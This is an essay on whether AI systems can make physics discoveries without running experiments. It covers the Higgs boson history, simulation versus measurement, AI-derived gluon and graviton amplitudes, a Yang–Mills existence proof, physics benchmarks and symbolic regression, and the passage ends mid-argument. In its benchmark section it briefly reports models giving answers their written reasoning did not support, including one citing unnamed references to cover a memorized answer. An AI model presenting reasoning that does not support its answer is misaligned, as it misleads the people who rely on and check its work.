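# Can AI make physics discoveries without running the experiments itself?

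## What a physics discovery involves and who does each part

A physics discovery is a previously unknown particle, law or effect, or a consequence of known laws that nobody had worked out before. Physicists make discoveries partly by reasoning and calculation and partly by experiment, which means acting on a physical system and measuring how it responds. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a good deal of the reasoning and calculation. Whether it can make discoveries while people and instruments do the measuring depends on which parts of the work need contact with the physical world, and on what counts as a discovery.

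Most of the AI systems in question are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, calculate and write code on request. A language model acts as an agent when it works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a programming environment or a laboratory instrument. Some older programs are much narrower, such as those for symbolic regression, which search for a short formula that fits a set of measurements. All of these systems can do theory generation, meaning they can produce candidate results by reasoning, calculation or data analysis, without handling apparatus. A candidate result is a formula, law, theory or prediction that has not yet been confirmed by proof or measurement.

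### The steps of a discovery

Philosophers have never agreed on how much of the process the word "discovery" covers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* the meanings run from a single moment of insight to any successful piece of science. William Whewell, writing in 1840, put three things under the word: a "happy thought", the work of developing that thought until it ties the known facts together, and the testing of the result. Many twentieth-century philosophers kept only the happy thought and moved testing to a separate heading, justification. A finer division is more useful for asking what a machine could do:

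1. Posing a question: picking out something that current physics leaves unexplained.
2. Deriving consequences of known laws: working out, by mathematics or computation, what accepted equations imply.
3. Finding a law in data: looking for a regularity in measurements that someone has already made.
4. Proposing a new theory: writing down laws or entities that go beyond the accepted ones.
5. Checking the theory on paper: looking for contradictions within it, or with what physicists have already measured.
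6. Designing an experiment: deciding what to measure, with what apparatus and how precisely.
7. Running the experiment.
8. Judging the outcome: deciding whether the effect is real, and what it is an effect of.

Actual research returns to earlier steps and skips others. The discovery of the Higgs boson is a good example because nearly every step is on record, with names and dates.

### How physicists found the Higgs boson

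The photon, the particle that carries the electromagnetic force, has no mass, and the force has a long range. In 1935 Hideki Yukawa reasoned that a short-range force, such as those inside the atomic nucleus, must have a carrier with mass. In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a promising kind of theory for the nuclear force, but its carrier was massless, and Wolfgang Pauli and others objected that no such particle was known. This raised the question of how the carrier could acquire mass without spoiling the symmetry on which the theory was based.

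Derivation at first made the problem worse. Jeffrey Goldstone, Abdus Salam and Steven Weinberg proved, under very general assumptions, that "spontaneous" symmetry breaking, where the equations have a symmetry that the lowest-energy state lacks, produces another massless particle. The solution came in the summer of 1964. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The BEH-Mechanism, Interactions with Short Range Forces and Scalar Particles* (2013), François Englert and Robert Brout submitted their paper on 26 June and Peter Higgs submitted two, on 27 July and 31 August. Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble followed in October. These physicists showed that in theories of the Yang–Mills type, the two unwanted massless particles combine into a single carrier with mass. The mechanism can also leave behind a separate massive particle. Only Higgs's second paper mentioned that particle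 explicitly, according to Ellis, Gaillard and Nanopoulos's *An Updated Historical Profile of the Higgs Boson* (2015).

The Higgs story has no clear case of finding a law in data, but there is one from the same years. Physicists were finding particles by the dozen at new accelerators at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and at Brookhaven in the United States. From these measurements, Murray Gell-Mann found a symmetry in 1961 that sorted the particles into families.

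Checking on paper took years, and few physicists cared about the 1964 papers until it succeeded. In 1971 Gerard 't Hooft gave the first proof that theories of this type yield finite, usable predictions, and he completed the proof with Martinus Veltman. Paper could not supply everything, though. In the notation of the Academy's background paper the mass of the Higgs boson is

m = √(λ/2) × v

where v is about 246 GeV (physicists state particle masses in units of energy, and a proton comes to a little under 1 GeV). Earlier measurements of the weak nuclear force fix v. The number λ, the strength with which the Higgs field acts on itself, is free. Theorists could set limits: if the mass is too small, empty space itself is not fully stable, and if it is far above 1,000 GeV, some calculated probabilities exceed one. Between those limits somebody had to go and look. The mass that experimenters eventually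 found, about 125 GeV, puts λ at roughly 0.52.

Theorists also had to work out what the particle would look like in a detector. Ellis, Gaillard and Nanopoulos made the first systematic attempt in 1975. They calculated how often a Higgs boson would decay into two photons, and that decay became one of the two main signals in the 2012 discovery. They ended their paper by apologizing to experimenters for "having no idea what is the mass of the Higgs boson" and saying that they did not want to encourage big searches.

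Planning for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which found the Higgs boson, goes back to two workshops in 1984, and CERN's council approved it in 1994. The United States had begun a more powerful collider but cancelled it in 1993 as costs rose. The design of such experiments depends on theory, sometimes heavily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes a search for neutral currents, a form of the weak force, whose apparatus was originally designed to record an event only if it contained a muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Neutral currents do not produce that muon, so the experimenters would have missed the effect. They changed the design only after learning how important the effect was to theory.

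Running the experiments was by far the largest job. Physicists searched for the particle at an earlier CERN collider from 1989 to 2000 and could conclude only that, if it existed, it was heavier than 114.4 GeV. The LHC, in the same 27-kilometre tunnel, uses 1,232 superconducting magnets to bend its beams. Two groups of about 3,000 scientists each, ATLAS and CMS, searched through billions of collisions.

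The physicists then had to judge whether they had found a new particle. The ATLAS Collaboration (2012), in *Observation of a New Particle*, reported a signal of 5.9 standard deviations, and random fluctuation would produce one as strong with a probability of about 1.7 in a billion. For its two most precise channels, the group had tuned its selection rules on simulated collisions and frozen them before looking at the new 2012 data, so that it could not adjust the rules until a bump appeared. In the 1960s, physicists generally accepted a new particle at three standard deviations, until someone pointed out that they were plotting so many graphs a year that chance alone would probably produce a few such bumps. Even with the stronger signal, CERN (2012) announced only a particle "consistent with" the Higgs boson and warned that identifying it would take considerable time and data; the identification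 took another nine months.

### An old division of labour

The thousands of people who found the Higgs boson were not the ones who proposed it in 1964. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2013* (2013) credits Englert and Higgs with a "theoretical discovery" and the ATLAS and CMS experiments with confirming it. Similarly, Yukawa proposed a particle in 1935 that Cecil Powell found in 1947, and each man received his own Nobel Prize. An AI system that proposes theories and leaves the measuring to others would therefore be doing what theorists have done for generations.

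The theorists of 1964 still depended on experiment. They started from a short-range force that experimenters had already established, and they borrowed the idea of broken symmetry from work on superconductors, which physicists had studied in the laboratory for decades. An AI without a laboratory likewise starts from the large body of measurements other people have made.

### Why simulation belongs with theory

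Simulation doesn't remove the need for measurement, because it computes what assumed laws imply, usually step by step and approximately. Its output may look just like instrument readings, even if the assumed laws are wrong. Physicists can simulate proton collisions with or without a Higgs boson, and both simulations will produce plausible graphs. To learn whether the Higgs boson exists, ATLAS had to compare such simulations with recorded collisions. It also used measured decays of well-known particles to correct the simulation of its own detector.

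*Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) explains that engineers and climate scientists judge whether to trust a simulation in two parts, verification and validation. Verification checks whether the program has solved its equations accurately. Validation checks whether those equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose, mainly by comparing the output with observations. The philosopher Eric Winsberg objects that the two are hard to separate in practice, since modellers often choose equations partly because a computer can handle them. That seems right, and it is another reason not to treat a simulation's output as a measurement.

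Philosophers disagree about whether simulations are experiments. Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, defines an experiment as intervening on a system and observing its reaction, and argues that simulations are not experiments. Arnold (2011) argues the same in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*. Margaret Morrison, however, argues that much of what particle physicists call experiment consists of adjusting and comparing values inside models, so simulation is on a par with it. Wendy Parker points out that a good simulation of the solar system represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could, which is probably the hardest point for the sceptics to answer. She is right, but only because centuries of observation support the laws in the program. The simulation extends that evidence to new cases but adds no evidence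 about whether the laws hold.

That extension is very useful where the laws are well established. John von Neumann, an early advocate of computers in physics, noted that people were carrying out many difficult experiments only to establish facts they could in principle have derived. A good enough calculation could replace each of those experiments.

### Three arrangements

There are, then, three ways to combine an AI system with measurement, and arguments about "AI doing physics" often slide from one to another.

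Some work needs no new experiment because the AI reasons from accepted laws or analyses existing data. Before the LHC found the Higgs boson, physicists used precise measurements of other particles to estimate its mass at 94 GeV, give or take roughly 25 to 30, with an upper limit of 152 GeV. The estimate was respectable, but it assumed that the particle existed, which was still in doubt.

In other work, the AI proposes a theory to test or designs the test itself, and people or instruments make the measurements. A human-run experiment is one that people carry out, whoever or whatever designed it. A technician who follows an AI system's instructions line by line is still running one. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, mention quantum experiments that software designed and laboratories later performed.

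Finally, the AI may control the apparatus. Autonomous experimental control means that an AI system chooses, starts, adjusts and stops physical experiments without a person approving each step. Self-driving laboratories work this way, with software choosing the next experiment and machines carrying it out. Automation alone is not autonomous control. At ATLAS, automatic triggers selected which collisions to keep, far too fast for anyone to approve each one, but people had set the thresholds and chosen what to look for.

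### Three meanings of "discovery"

The title question has no single answer because the word covers results that need different kinds of support.

A discovery can be a proved consequence of accepted laws. Goldstone, Salam and Weinberg's theorem is one example, and so is a 2026 formula for collisions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which a language model first conjectured. Such results can be unexpected and hard to reach. Krenn and Champion note that superconductivity cannot be read directly off the equations that govern it. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that for some systems, even when every rule is known, the only way to find the behaviour is to compute it step by step. But the whole job is reasoning and calculation, so an AI can make this kind of discovery without any experiment. The proof shows only what the laws imply, so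 if the laws are wrong, the result may not describe nature even though the proof is valid.

A discovery can also be a law that fits data. Johannes Kepler found his laws of planetary motion largely in observations that another astronomer, Tycho Brahe, had made. An AI can do the same kind of work without making the observations itself, provided that good enough data exist. The law may still fail outside the range of the measurements behind it, and the data may fit a rival theory equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. For example, Englert and Brout described two versions of their mechanism, one with a fundamental particle and one with a composite particle, and nearly fifty years of other measurements did not settle which was right.

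Most people, though, use "discovery" to mean a confirmed claim about nature, such as "the Higgs boson exists". Such claims are subject to Richard Feynman's principle that "the test of all knowledge is experiment", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*. An AI can propose the claim, as Higgs did, and can help to design the test and analyse the result. Somebody must also make the measurements, though it need not be the AI. Higgs's particle remained a candidate result for 48 years until experiments confirmed it.

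The measurement does not always have to be new. Ellis and colleagues recall that in the 1970s, physicists used data on neutrons scattering off atomic nuclei to rule out any Higgs boson lighter than 15 MeV (0.015 GeV). The actual Higgs boson is about 8,000 times heavier than that limit, and no data that existed then could have revealed it.

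## Deriving new results from laws already known

Deriving new results from known laws is a good place to start asking what an AI system can add to physics, because anyone who knows the methods can redo a derivation. The gluon formula of February 2026 is worth examining in detail because the published work includes the long answer, the short answer and the proof, and identifies which parts came from a language model.

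### The amplitude that textbooks set to zero

A scattering amplitude is a number for a collision with specified incoming and outgoing particles. The square of its size gives the probability that this collision will happen. To calculate it, physicists draw every way the collision can unfold, as networks of lines and junctions called Feynman diagrams, and add up one term per diagram. Even at "tree level", which keeps only the diagrams without closed loops, a collision of n gluons involves on the order of n! terms, which is more than three million for ten gluons. But the sum often simplifies to a short expression, and in 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published a one-term formula that covers a whole family of gluon collisions.

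In that family, two gluons have negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity. Helicity is the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion, and for a massless particle it is either positive or negative. If only one gluon has negative helicity, the textbook answer for the tree-level amplitude is zero.

The textbook argument that an amplitude with a single minus gluon is zero relies on counting. Each gluon has a polarization vector, which describes how its field is oriented. In every term of the amplitude, each polarization vector must multiply either another polarization vector or a momentum. Physicists have some freedom in how they write these vectors, and the choice cannot affect the final answer. With a single minus gluon, one choice makes the polarization vectors of all n gluons perpendicular to one another, so any product of two of them is zero. A nonzero term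 would therefore need a separate momentum for each of the n vectors. But momenta enter only at the junctions of a diagram, which supply at most n − 2 of them, so every term is zero.

In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) pointed out a gap in this argument. The convenient choice requires dividing by quantities written ⟨1a⟩, where gluon 1 is the one with negative helicity and a is any of the others. If any of these quantities is zero, that choice is not available, and the counting no longer proves that the amplitude is zero.

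To see when that happens, split the momentum of each massless particle into two halves, as specialists routinely do. For particles i and j, the bracket ⟨ij⟩ compares their first halves and [ij] compares their second halves. Together they give the square of the combined momentum:

(pᵢ + pⱼ)² = ⟨ij⟩ × [ij]

In ordinary spacetime the two halves mirror each other, so both brackets vanish together when the particles fly exactly parallel. In Klein space, a mathematical variant with two dimensions of time and two of space, one bracket can vanish without the other. Guevara and colleagues call momenta "half-collinear" when every ⟨ij⟩ is zero but the [ij] need not be. The single-minus amplitude is nonzero only in this case. They believe it also exists for complex momenta, but particles in a real collider do not have those either.

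### From thirty-two terms to four factors

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the human authors worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. Once they had removed some standard factors, each answer was a sum of products of signs. The three-gluon answer is s(1, 2), where s(i, j) is the sign of [ij], either +1 or −1. The answer has two terms for four gluons, eight for five and thirty-two for six. At that point, the paper notes that a more concise formula is clearly needed.

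GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, found one for the case where the minus gluon comes in and all the plus gluons go out, like one particle decaying into many. It reduced the six-gluon answer to a product of four short factors and the smaller cases to fewer. It then guessed the pattern for any number of gluons:

A = f₂ × f₃ × … × fₙ₋₁, with fₘ = ½ [s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2…m)]

where s(1, 2…m) compares gluon 1 with gluons 2 to m taken together.

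In this regime each gluon has an energy and a number x that gives its direction. The incoming gluon's x is the average of the outgoing gluons' x values, weighted by energy. The factor fₘ in the formula is +1 if gluon m has a larger x than the next gluon and the average x of gluons 2 to m is larger than x₁. It is −1 if both comparisons are reversed, and 0 if only one is. The whole amplitude can therefore only be +1, −1 or 0.

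Take three outgoing gluons of equal energy with x = 6, 5 and 1, in that order, so that x₁ = 4. Both factors are +1, and so is the amplitude. Now swap the first two. The first factor becomes 0 and the amplitude vanishes. (The order matters because physicists split a gluon amplitude into pieces, one for each cyclic order of the gluons.)

A guess that fits every case up to six gluons can still fail at seven. An internal version of GPT-5.2 then worked on the problem for roughly 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The published proof starts from a rule that builds each amplitude out of smaller ones by dividing the outgoing gluons into consecutive groups in every possible way. Each group's weight includes several factors that are either one or zero. In any group of two or more gluons whose energies are all positive, at least one factor is zero, so the group contributes nothing.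 Only the division in which each gluon stands alone remains, and it rearranges into the product above.

The human authors then checked by hand that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a 1988 method that builds large tree amplitudes from small ones and is equivalent to adding up the Feynman diagrams. They also tested it against conditions that every gluon amplitude has to meet, including Steven Weinberg's soft theorem. As the energy of one gluon falls to zero, the amplitude must approach the amplitude without that gluon, times a known factor. This is easy to see for the last gluon in the order, because fₙ₋₁ is that factor.

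### What the people supplied

By this account, the physicists supplied the question, the special regime where the answer might not be zero, and the worked cases. That work was not routine. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, who was not an author, said in OpenAI's announcement that he had been curious about these processes since he first encountered them about fifteen years earlier. GPT-5.2 Pro worked on a much narrower problem, with a few long answers to compress and a reliable way to test any guess. Arkani-Hamed said he had long suspected that computers could automate the finding of simple formulas, and that this example seemed especially well suited to modern AI tools.

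Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the paper "journal-level research". Both comments come from an announcement by a company that employed two of the five authors, so they are weak evidence of what the field thinks. Specialists have since had to qualify the old rule, which is probably more telling. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (August 2026) gives an argument for why the amplitudes vanish, then notes the half-collinear exceptions.

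The second result needed less human groundwork. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro the finished gluon paper and asked for the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the particles that would carry gravity in a quantum theory. The standard view was that these amplitudes were also zero, and *n-point amplitudes with a single negative-helicity graviton* (2015) dismisses the tree-level case in one sentence. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that the model drafted the paper and solved the problem using the directed matrix-tree theorem, a result from graph theory that the researchers had not expected to see there.

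In the general half-collinear case, the five-graviton amplitude has 44 terms when written out in full. In one restricted region, it simplifies to three factors. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) derives this simple form in two ways. One derivation assumes that a known infinite-dimensional symmetry of gravity applies and that the amplitude varies smoothly within the region. The other uses a Berends–Giele recursion, so it doesn't assume the symmetry. According to OpenAI, much of the time between the two papers was spent confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up, rather than coming up with the ideas.

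### Yang–Mills theory

These are narrow questions, and by the autumn of 2026 AI systems were working on much broader ones. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong and weak forces and, in its simplest version, electromagnetism. Their approximations and simulations agree well with experiment, but nobody had shown that they approximate a mathematically well-defined theory. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a post on a physics blog, explains that this is what mathematicians meant when they said the theory had not been proved to exist.

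Proving that the theory exists is the first half of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The second half is proving that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. The second half matters more for understanding nature, because gluons have no mass but the particles built from them do.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had settled the question of existence. It described its new manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize the checking. David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on Yang–Mills theory, organized the checking for that problem, and four other physicists joined him. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written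 proof was 1,147 pages long. OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

A computer could check the steps of the proof, so the committee concentrated on what the theorem stated. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills. The physicists wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

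The confirmed result is the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which has only force-carrying fields and no quarks. The mass gap remains unproved and nobody has won the prize (Antipov, 2026, *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, a Russian explainer of 1 December). OpenAI's announcement also covered quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and completions of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles. Douglas and colleagues released the rest of the company's material on 25 November but marked every item as unassessed.

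It is harder to say how much of this the AI did. According to 4gravitons, OpenAI had published little about its method beyond a rough timeline. Douglas and colleagues found that the submission does not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on, so an outsider can't easily separate the model's ideas from those of earlier mathematical physicists. Even so, the AI produced a proof that a computer could check, for a problem people had considered too difficult to build a career on.

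Two other projects in the same area divide the work between people and AI differently. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) builds a related theory in two dimensions of spacetime instead of four. The researchers reached their main ideas between April 2025 and February 2026 without AI, apart from helpful conversations with ChatGPT about existing tools. Near the end, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol proved seven technical lemmas and propositions, and the researchers reviewed each one before using it.

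While a visiting scientist at OpenAI, Nathaniel Craig worked with GPT-6 Astra on defining the Standard Model on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous spacetime. He writes in his post for the company, *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, that the model helped turn an idea into a detailed proof. The definition is still only a candidate.

### How often models get a derivation right

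These successes are a biased sample of attempts, since few people write papers about derivations that went wrong. Tests with fixed problems and known answers give a better idea of how reliable the models are.

*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces 75 problems in quantum field theory, the framework behind all the results above. The problems range from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions, and each has a single closed-form answer. A program compares the model's formula with the correct one, and a language model judges the cases the program cannot settle. Of the 39 models tested in the October 2026 study, twelve scored above 95%, so the test is too easy for the best models. GPT-6.1 Sol, from September 2026, got all 75 right, while GPT-4o, from May 2024, got 57%.

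In one of the remaining errors, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, derived the correct expression and then multiplied it by a constant to match the form physicists usually write, although the problem had specified a different convention. Researchers looking for new results have reason to worry about this kind of error, because a new result may well differ from the familiar one.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the written reasoning supported the answer. On average across models, it did not in 7.2% of correct answers. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an expression that equals a constant, 2, and then gave the correct answer, which is not constant, after "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)". It had presumably memorized the answer, which is possible only for results that have already been published. The strongest models almost never gave correct answers that their reasoning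 did not support, which is some reassurance about the 2026 discoveries.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because a model must get every part of a problem right, including the supporting arguments. It has 63 "Reproduce" problems, which ask for the derivation of a published result, and 43 "Discover" problems, which change one condition in a published study and ask what follows. In one Discover problem, the published study covers pairs of solutions that merge, and the model must work out what happens when four merge at once, where known formulas stop working. None of the problems requires settling an open question in physics.

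Five models finished between 49% and 68% of the Reproduce problems. On Discover, scores without tools ranged from 19% for Qwen3.7-Max to 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With software for algebra and literature search, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 79% and DeepSeek v4 Pro rose from 56% to 77%.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% on the quantum field theory problems but finished only 68% of PHYRD's Reproduce set, even though it got 88% of the individual parts right. Most of its errors there were missing or unsupported arguments rather than wrong calculations. Of the 133 incomplete Reproduce answers from all five models, 78 fell short by a single part. A formula missing one normalization factor is nearly right as an exam answer but still wrong as a research result, so the gap between the two scores roughly reflects how much work a human checker still has to do.

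Tools helped with calculation errors but not with conceptual ones, such as applying a formula where its conditions no longer hold. On the Discover problems that models answered both with and without tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. The comparison isn't clean, because the two settings also gave the models different amounts of room to reason, and some models may have seen related results in training. The pattern does fit the Yang–Mills case, where a computer could confirm the steps but people had to notice that the theorem was too weak.

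### What a derived result says about nature

None of these cases required a measurement, since the starting equations and the tests were already on paper. The soft theorem and the recursion tested the gluon formula in many ways, much as an experiment would have. Each of these checks takes an afternoon or a month, while an experiment can take a decade and require a collider. People who could understand the results were scarce. More than two weeks after the Yang–Mills announcement, Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, reported that nobody could yet fully make sense of the proof.

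Some of these results describe nature much more directly than others. The gluon formula describes collisions in a spacetime with two time dimensions, which no detector will ever record, but it is useful for understanding equations that physicists already use. For instance, a simplified version of Yang–Mills theory has very rich classical solutions, and its tree amplitudes should contain the same information, yet they were thought to be almost trivial. Guevara and colleagues suggest that the newly found amplitudes may explain the mismatch.

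The existence proof contains no new prediction either. Physicists believed in Yang–Mills theory because its approximations matched accelerator results, and they would have kept believing in it if the proof had failed. 4gravitons expects this kind of rigour to matter mainly in disputed corner cases, where sceptics won't accept the usual shortcuts.

A derivation is most informative when it concerns something that can happen in a laboratory, under laws that experiments have tested closely. Calculations from the Standard Model agree with measurement to as many as 14 decimal places, though reaching that agreement took more than half a century of work. If an AI system correctly derived a new result of this kind, most physicists would expect it to be right even before anyone measured it. They would still want the measurement, in case the laws themselves are wrong, and finding replacement laws is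 a different task from deriving results from known ones.

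## Finding laws in data that already exist

An AI system can look for new laws in measurements that other people made, as Kepler did with Tycho Brahe's. The simplest software for this is symbolic regression. This section follows one small search in detail because much larger systems run into the same limits.

### How symbolic regression works

Ordinary curve fitting takes a formula of a fixed shape, such as a straight line, and adjusts its numbers until it matches the data. Symbolic regression searches for the shape as well. The user supplies the measurements, a way of measuring error, and a set of building blocks such as variables, constants, multiplication and square roots. *Machine-assisted discovery of relationships in astronomy* (2013) explains that limiting this set keeps the search manageable.

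In the classic method, which *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) traces back to 1985, a program generates many random formulas and keeps the ones that best fit the data. It makes new formulas by swapping parts between the ones it kept and changing pieces at random. It then repeats the process, loosely imitating biological evolution.

Fit alone is a poor guide, since a long enough formula can pass through any set of points. The program therefore penalizes length, for example by looking for the lowest value of

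score = error + penalty × number of building blocks

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) uses another approach, comparing the best formulas of different lengths and looking for the length at which the error drops sharply.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit. Use Earth's distance and Earth's year as the units, so that Earth's own values are both 1. Mars is then at 1.524 and takes 1.881 years, and Jupiter is at 5.203 and takes 11.86 years. Suppose the program has data for these three planets and tries four formulas for the period, where a is the distance:

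| Formula | Building blocks | Mars | Jupiter | Saturn (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1.52 | 5.20 | 9.5 |
| a × a | 3 | 2.32 | 27.07 | 91 |
| a × √a | 4 | 1.88 | 11.87 | 29.5 |
| 0.2453 × a × a + 1.0621 × a − 0.3074 | 11 | 1.88 | 11.86 | 32 |
| Observed period in years | | 1.88 | 11.86 | 29.5 |

The program can get from the second formula to the third by changing one a to √a, a kind of random change it makes often. The third formula is within 0.1% for both Mars and Jupiter. The fourth matches all three planets exactly, which is easy with three adjustable numbers, but it misses Saturn by more than two and a half years. With a reasonable penalty for length, the third formula scores best.

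Logarithms give a quick way to check this. If the period equals a raised to some power k, then k = log(period) / log(a). With natural logarithms, that is 0.6318 / 0.4213 for Mars and 2.4732 / 1.6492 for Jupiter. Both are about 1.5, and a × √a equals a to the power 1.5.

The search has found Kepler's rule, but the rule contains neither gravity nor masses. In Newton's theory the period also depends on the mass of the body at the centre:

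period² = 4π² × a³ / (G × M)

Here M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant that sets the strength of gravity. (The planet's own mass also matters, but very little.) Every planet in the data orbits the Sun, so M never varies, and in these units 4π² / (G × M) equals 1. No program could work out the role of M from these numbers. Without M, the rule fails for orbits around bodies with a different mass. For Jupiter's moon Io, it predicts an orbit of about 79 minutes, but the actual orbit takes about 42 hours. The Sun is roughly 1,050 times as massive as Jupiter, and the period depends on the square root of the mass, so the prediction is too short by a factor of about 32.

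Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, argue that one-step searches often produce long formulas with no physical meaning. Their program instead searches in stages, combining simpler findings into larger ones, and it retraced the path from Kepler's third law to Newton's law of gravitation.

### Programs that rediscovered mechanics

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a program, now known as Eureqa, that searched recordings of moving objects for conserved quantities such as energy. Such a search can easily return trivial answers, since any fixed number, such as 7, also never changes. Eureqa therefore scored each formula on whether it correctly implied how fast one measured variable changes relative to another. For a weight on a spring with position x and speed v, x² + v² stays constant in suitable units. This implies that v falls at a rate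 of x/v as x rises, which the program can check against the recording.

According to Schmidt and Lipson's abstract, quoted in *Scientists in silico?* (2017), the program worked "without any prior knowledge about physics". *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2012) disputes this. It proves that for general systems the program's score is flat, so it can't separate good formulas from bad ones. It argues that where the score does work, it contains a consequence of Hamilton's equations, a standard way of writing the laws of mechanics. This is a strong objection to the claim about prior knowledge but a much weaker one to using the program, since physicists usually have prior knowledge and want to use it.

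Ten years later, in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), another group recovered the law of gravitation from real data: 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. Applying symbolic regression directly to these data was impractical, so they first trained a neural network to simulate the motion, with one part of the network computing the force between each pair of bodies. They then ran symbolic regression on that part alone and got an equation equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that the design imposed Newton's laws of motion from the start, so the program only had to find the force.

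Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, wanted a program to develop the concepts too. They gave it 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, inclined planes and orbiting bodies, and added random errors to the data. At the start it had only the objects, the geometry, the settings of each experiment, and positions and times. In one run it might hang balls from a spring, record how far the spring stretches, and store that number as a property of each ball, which we would call its mass. It could also measure mass from how fast a ball on a spring oscillates, and it recognized that the two numbers agree.

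AI-Newton builds general laws by correcting ones that fail. For example, it finds that kinetic energy stays constant when balls collide elastically, but not when a spring is involved. It then searches for a simple term to add so that the total stays constant, and identifies the energy stored in the spring. With up to 1,200 attempts per run, it found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average, including conservation of energy and Newton's second law.

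The paper's title includes "without Prior Physical Knowledge", and AI-Newton did start with much less than Eureqa. But the researchers chose the 46 experiments, decided that algebra and differentiation were enough, and generated the data from Newton's equations, so there was certain to be a short law to find. Real measurements may not follow a short law, and nobody knows in advance which concepts will be needed to describe them.

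Language models raise a different problem because they are trained on textbooks. *A-SR* (2026) argues that recovering well-known physics formulas is no longer enough evidence of discovery, since a model can recognize a problem from the names of its variables or their units. One remedy is to rewrite familiar equations in unfamiliar forms. On such a test in *Think like a Scientist* (2026), the ordinary symbolic regression program PySR recovered the exact formula in 38% of cases. An agent that used a language model to guide the search did so in 35% of cases with one attempt and 42% with the best of three, in less than a third of PySR's time. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so current models would probably do better.

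Language models can help find formulas that aren't in any textbook. In *Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one to steer a search through data on materials, which cut the number of possibilities by a factor of about 100,000. They found new formulas for a material's resistance to compression, for its band gap (which determines how it conducts electricity) and for how well it speeds up a reaction that produces oxygen. The formulas are simpler and more accurate than earlier ones. They resemble Kepler's rule more than Newton's law, since they describe a pattern but not its cause.

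### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Symbolic regression produces a formula that people can read. Most modern AI systems, however, are neural networks trained to predict, and predicting the motion of planets very well doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned gravity.

Vafa and colleagues tested this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained the network to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.)

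The researchers then trained the network a little further so that it would output the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had been using Newton's law, but it predicted the forces poorly, even for our own solar system. When they ran symbolic regression on its answers for five different samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the planet's mass and not on its distance from the star. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the test worked. The network seems to have learned many rules that each work only in some cases, instead of one general law.

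There are two main replies. *The Observer Effect in World Models* makes the first, which is that the extra training may itself have damaged what the network knew. This 2026 paper reads the force out of the network without retraining it and reports recovering the inverse-square law. I am not persuaded,

 though, because the simplest formula in the paper, 1 / (1/r + 1.16), grows with the distance r, while gravity weakens.

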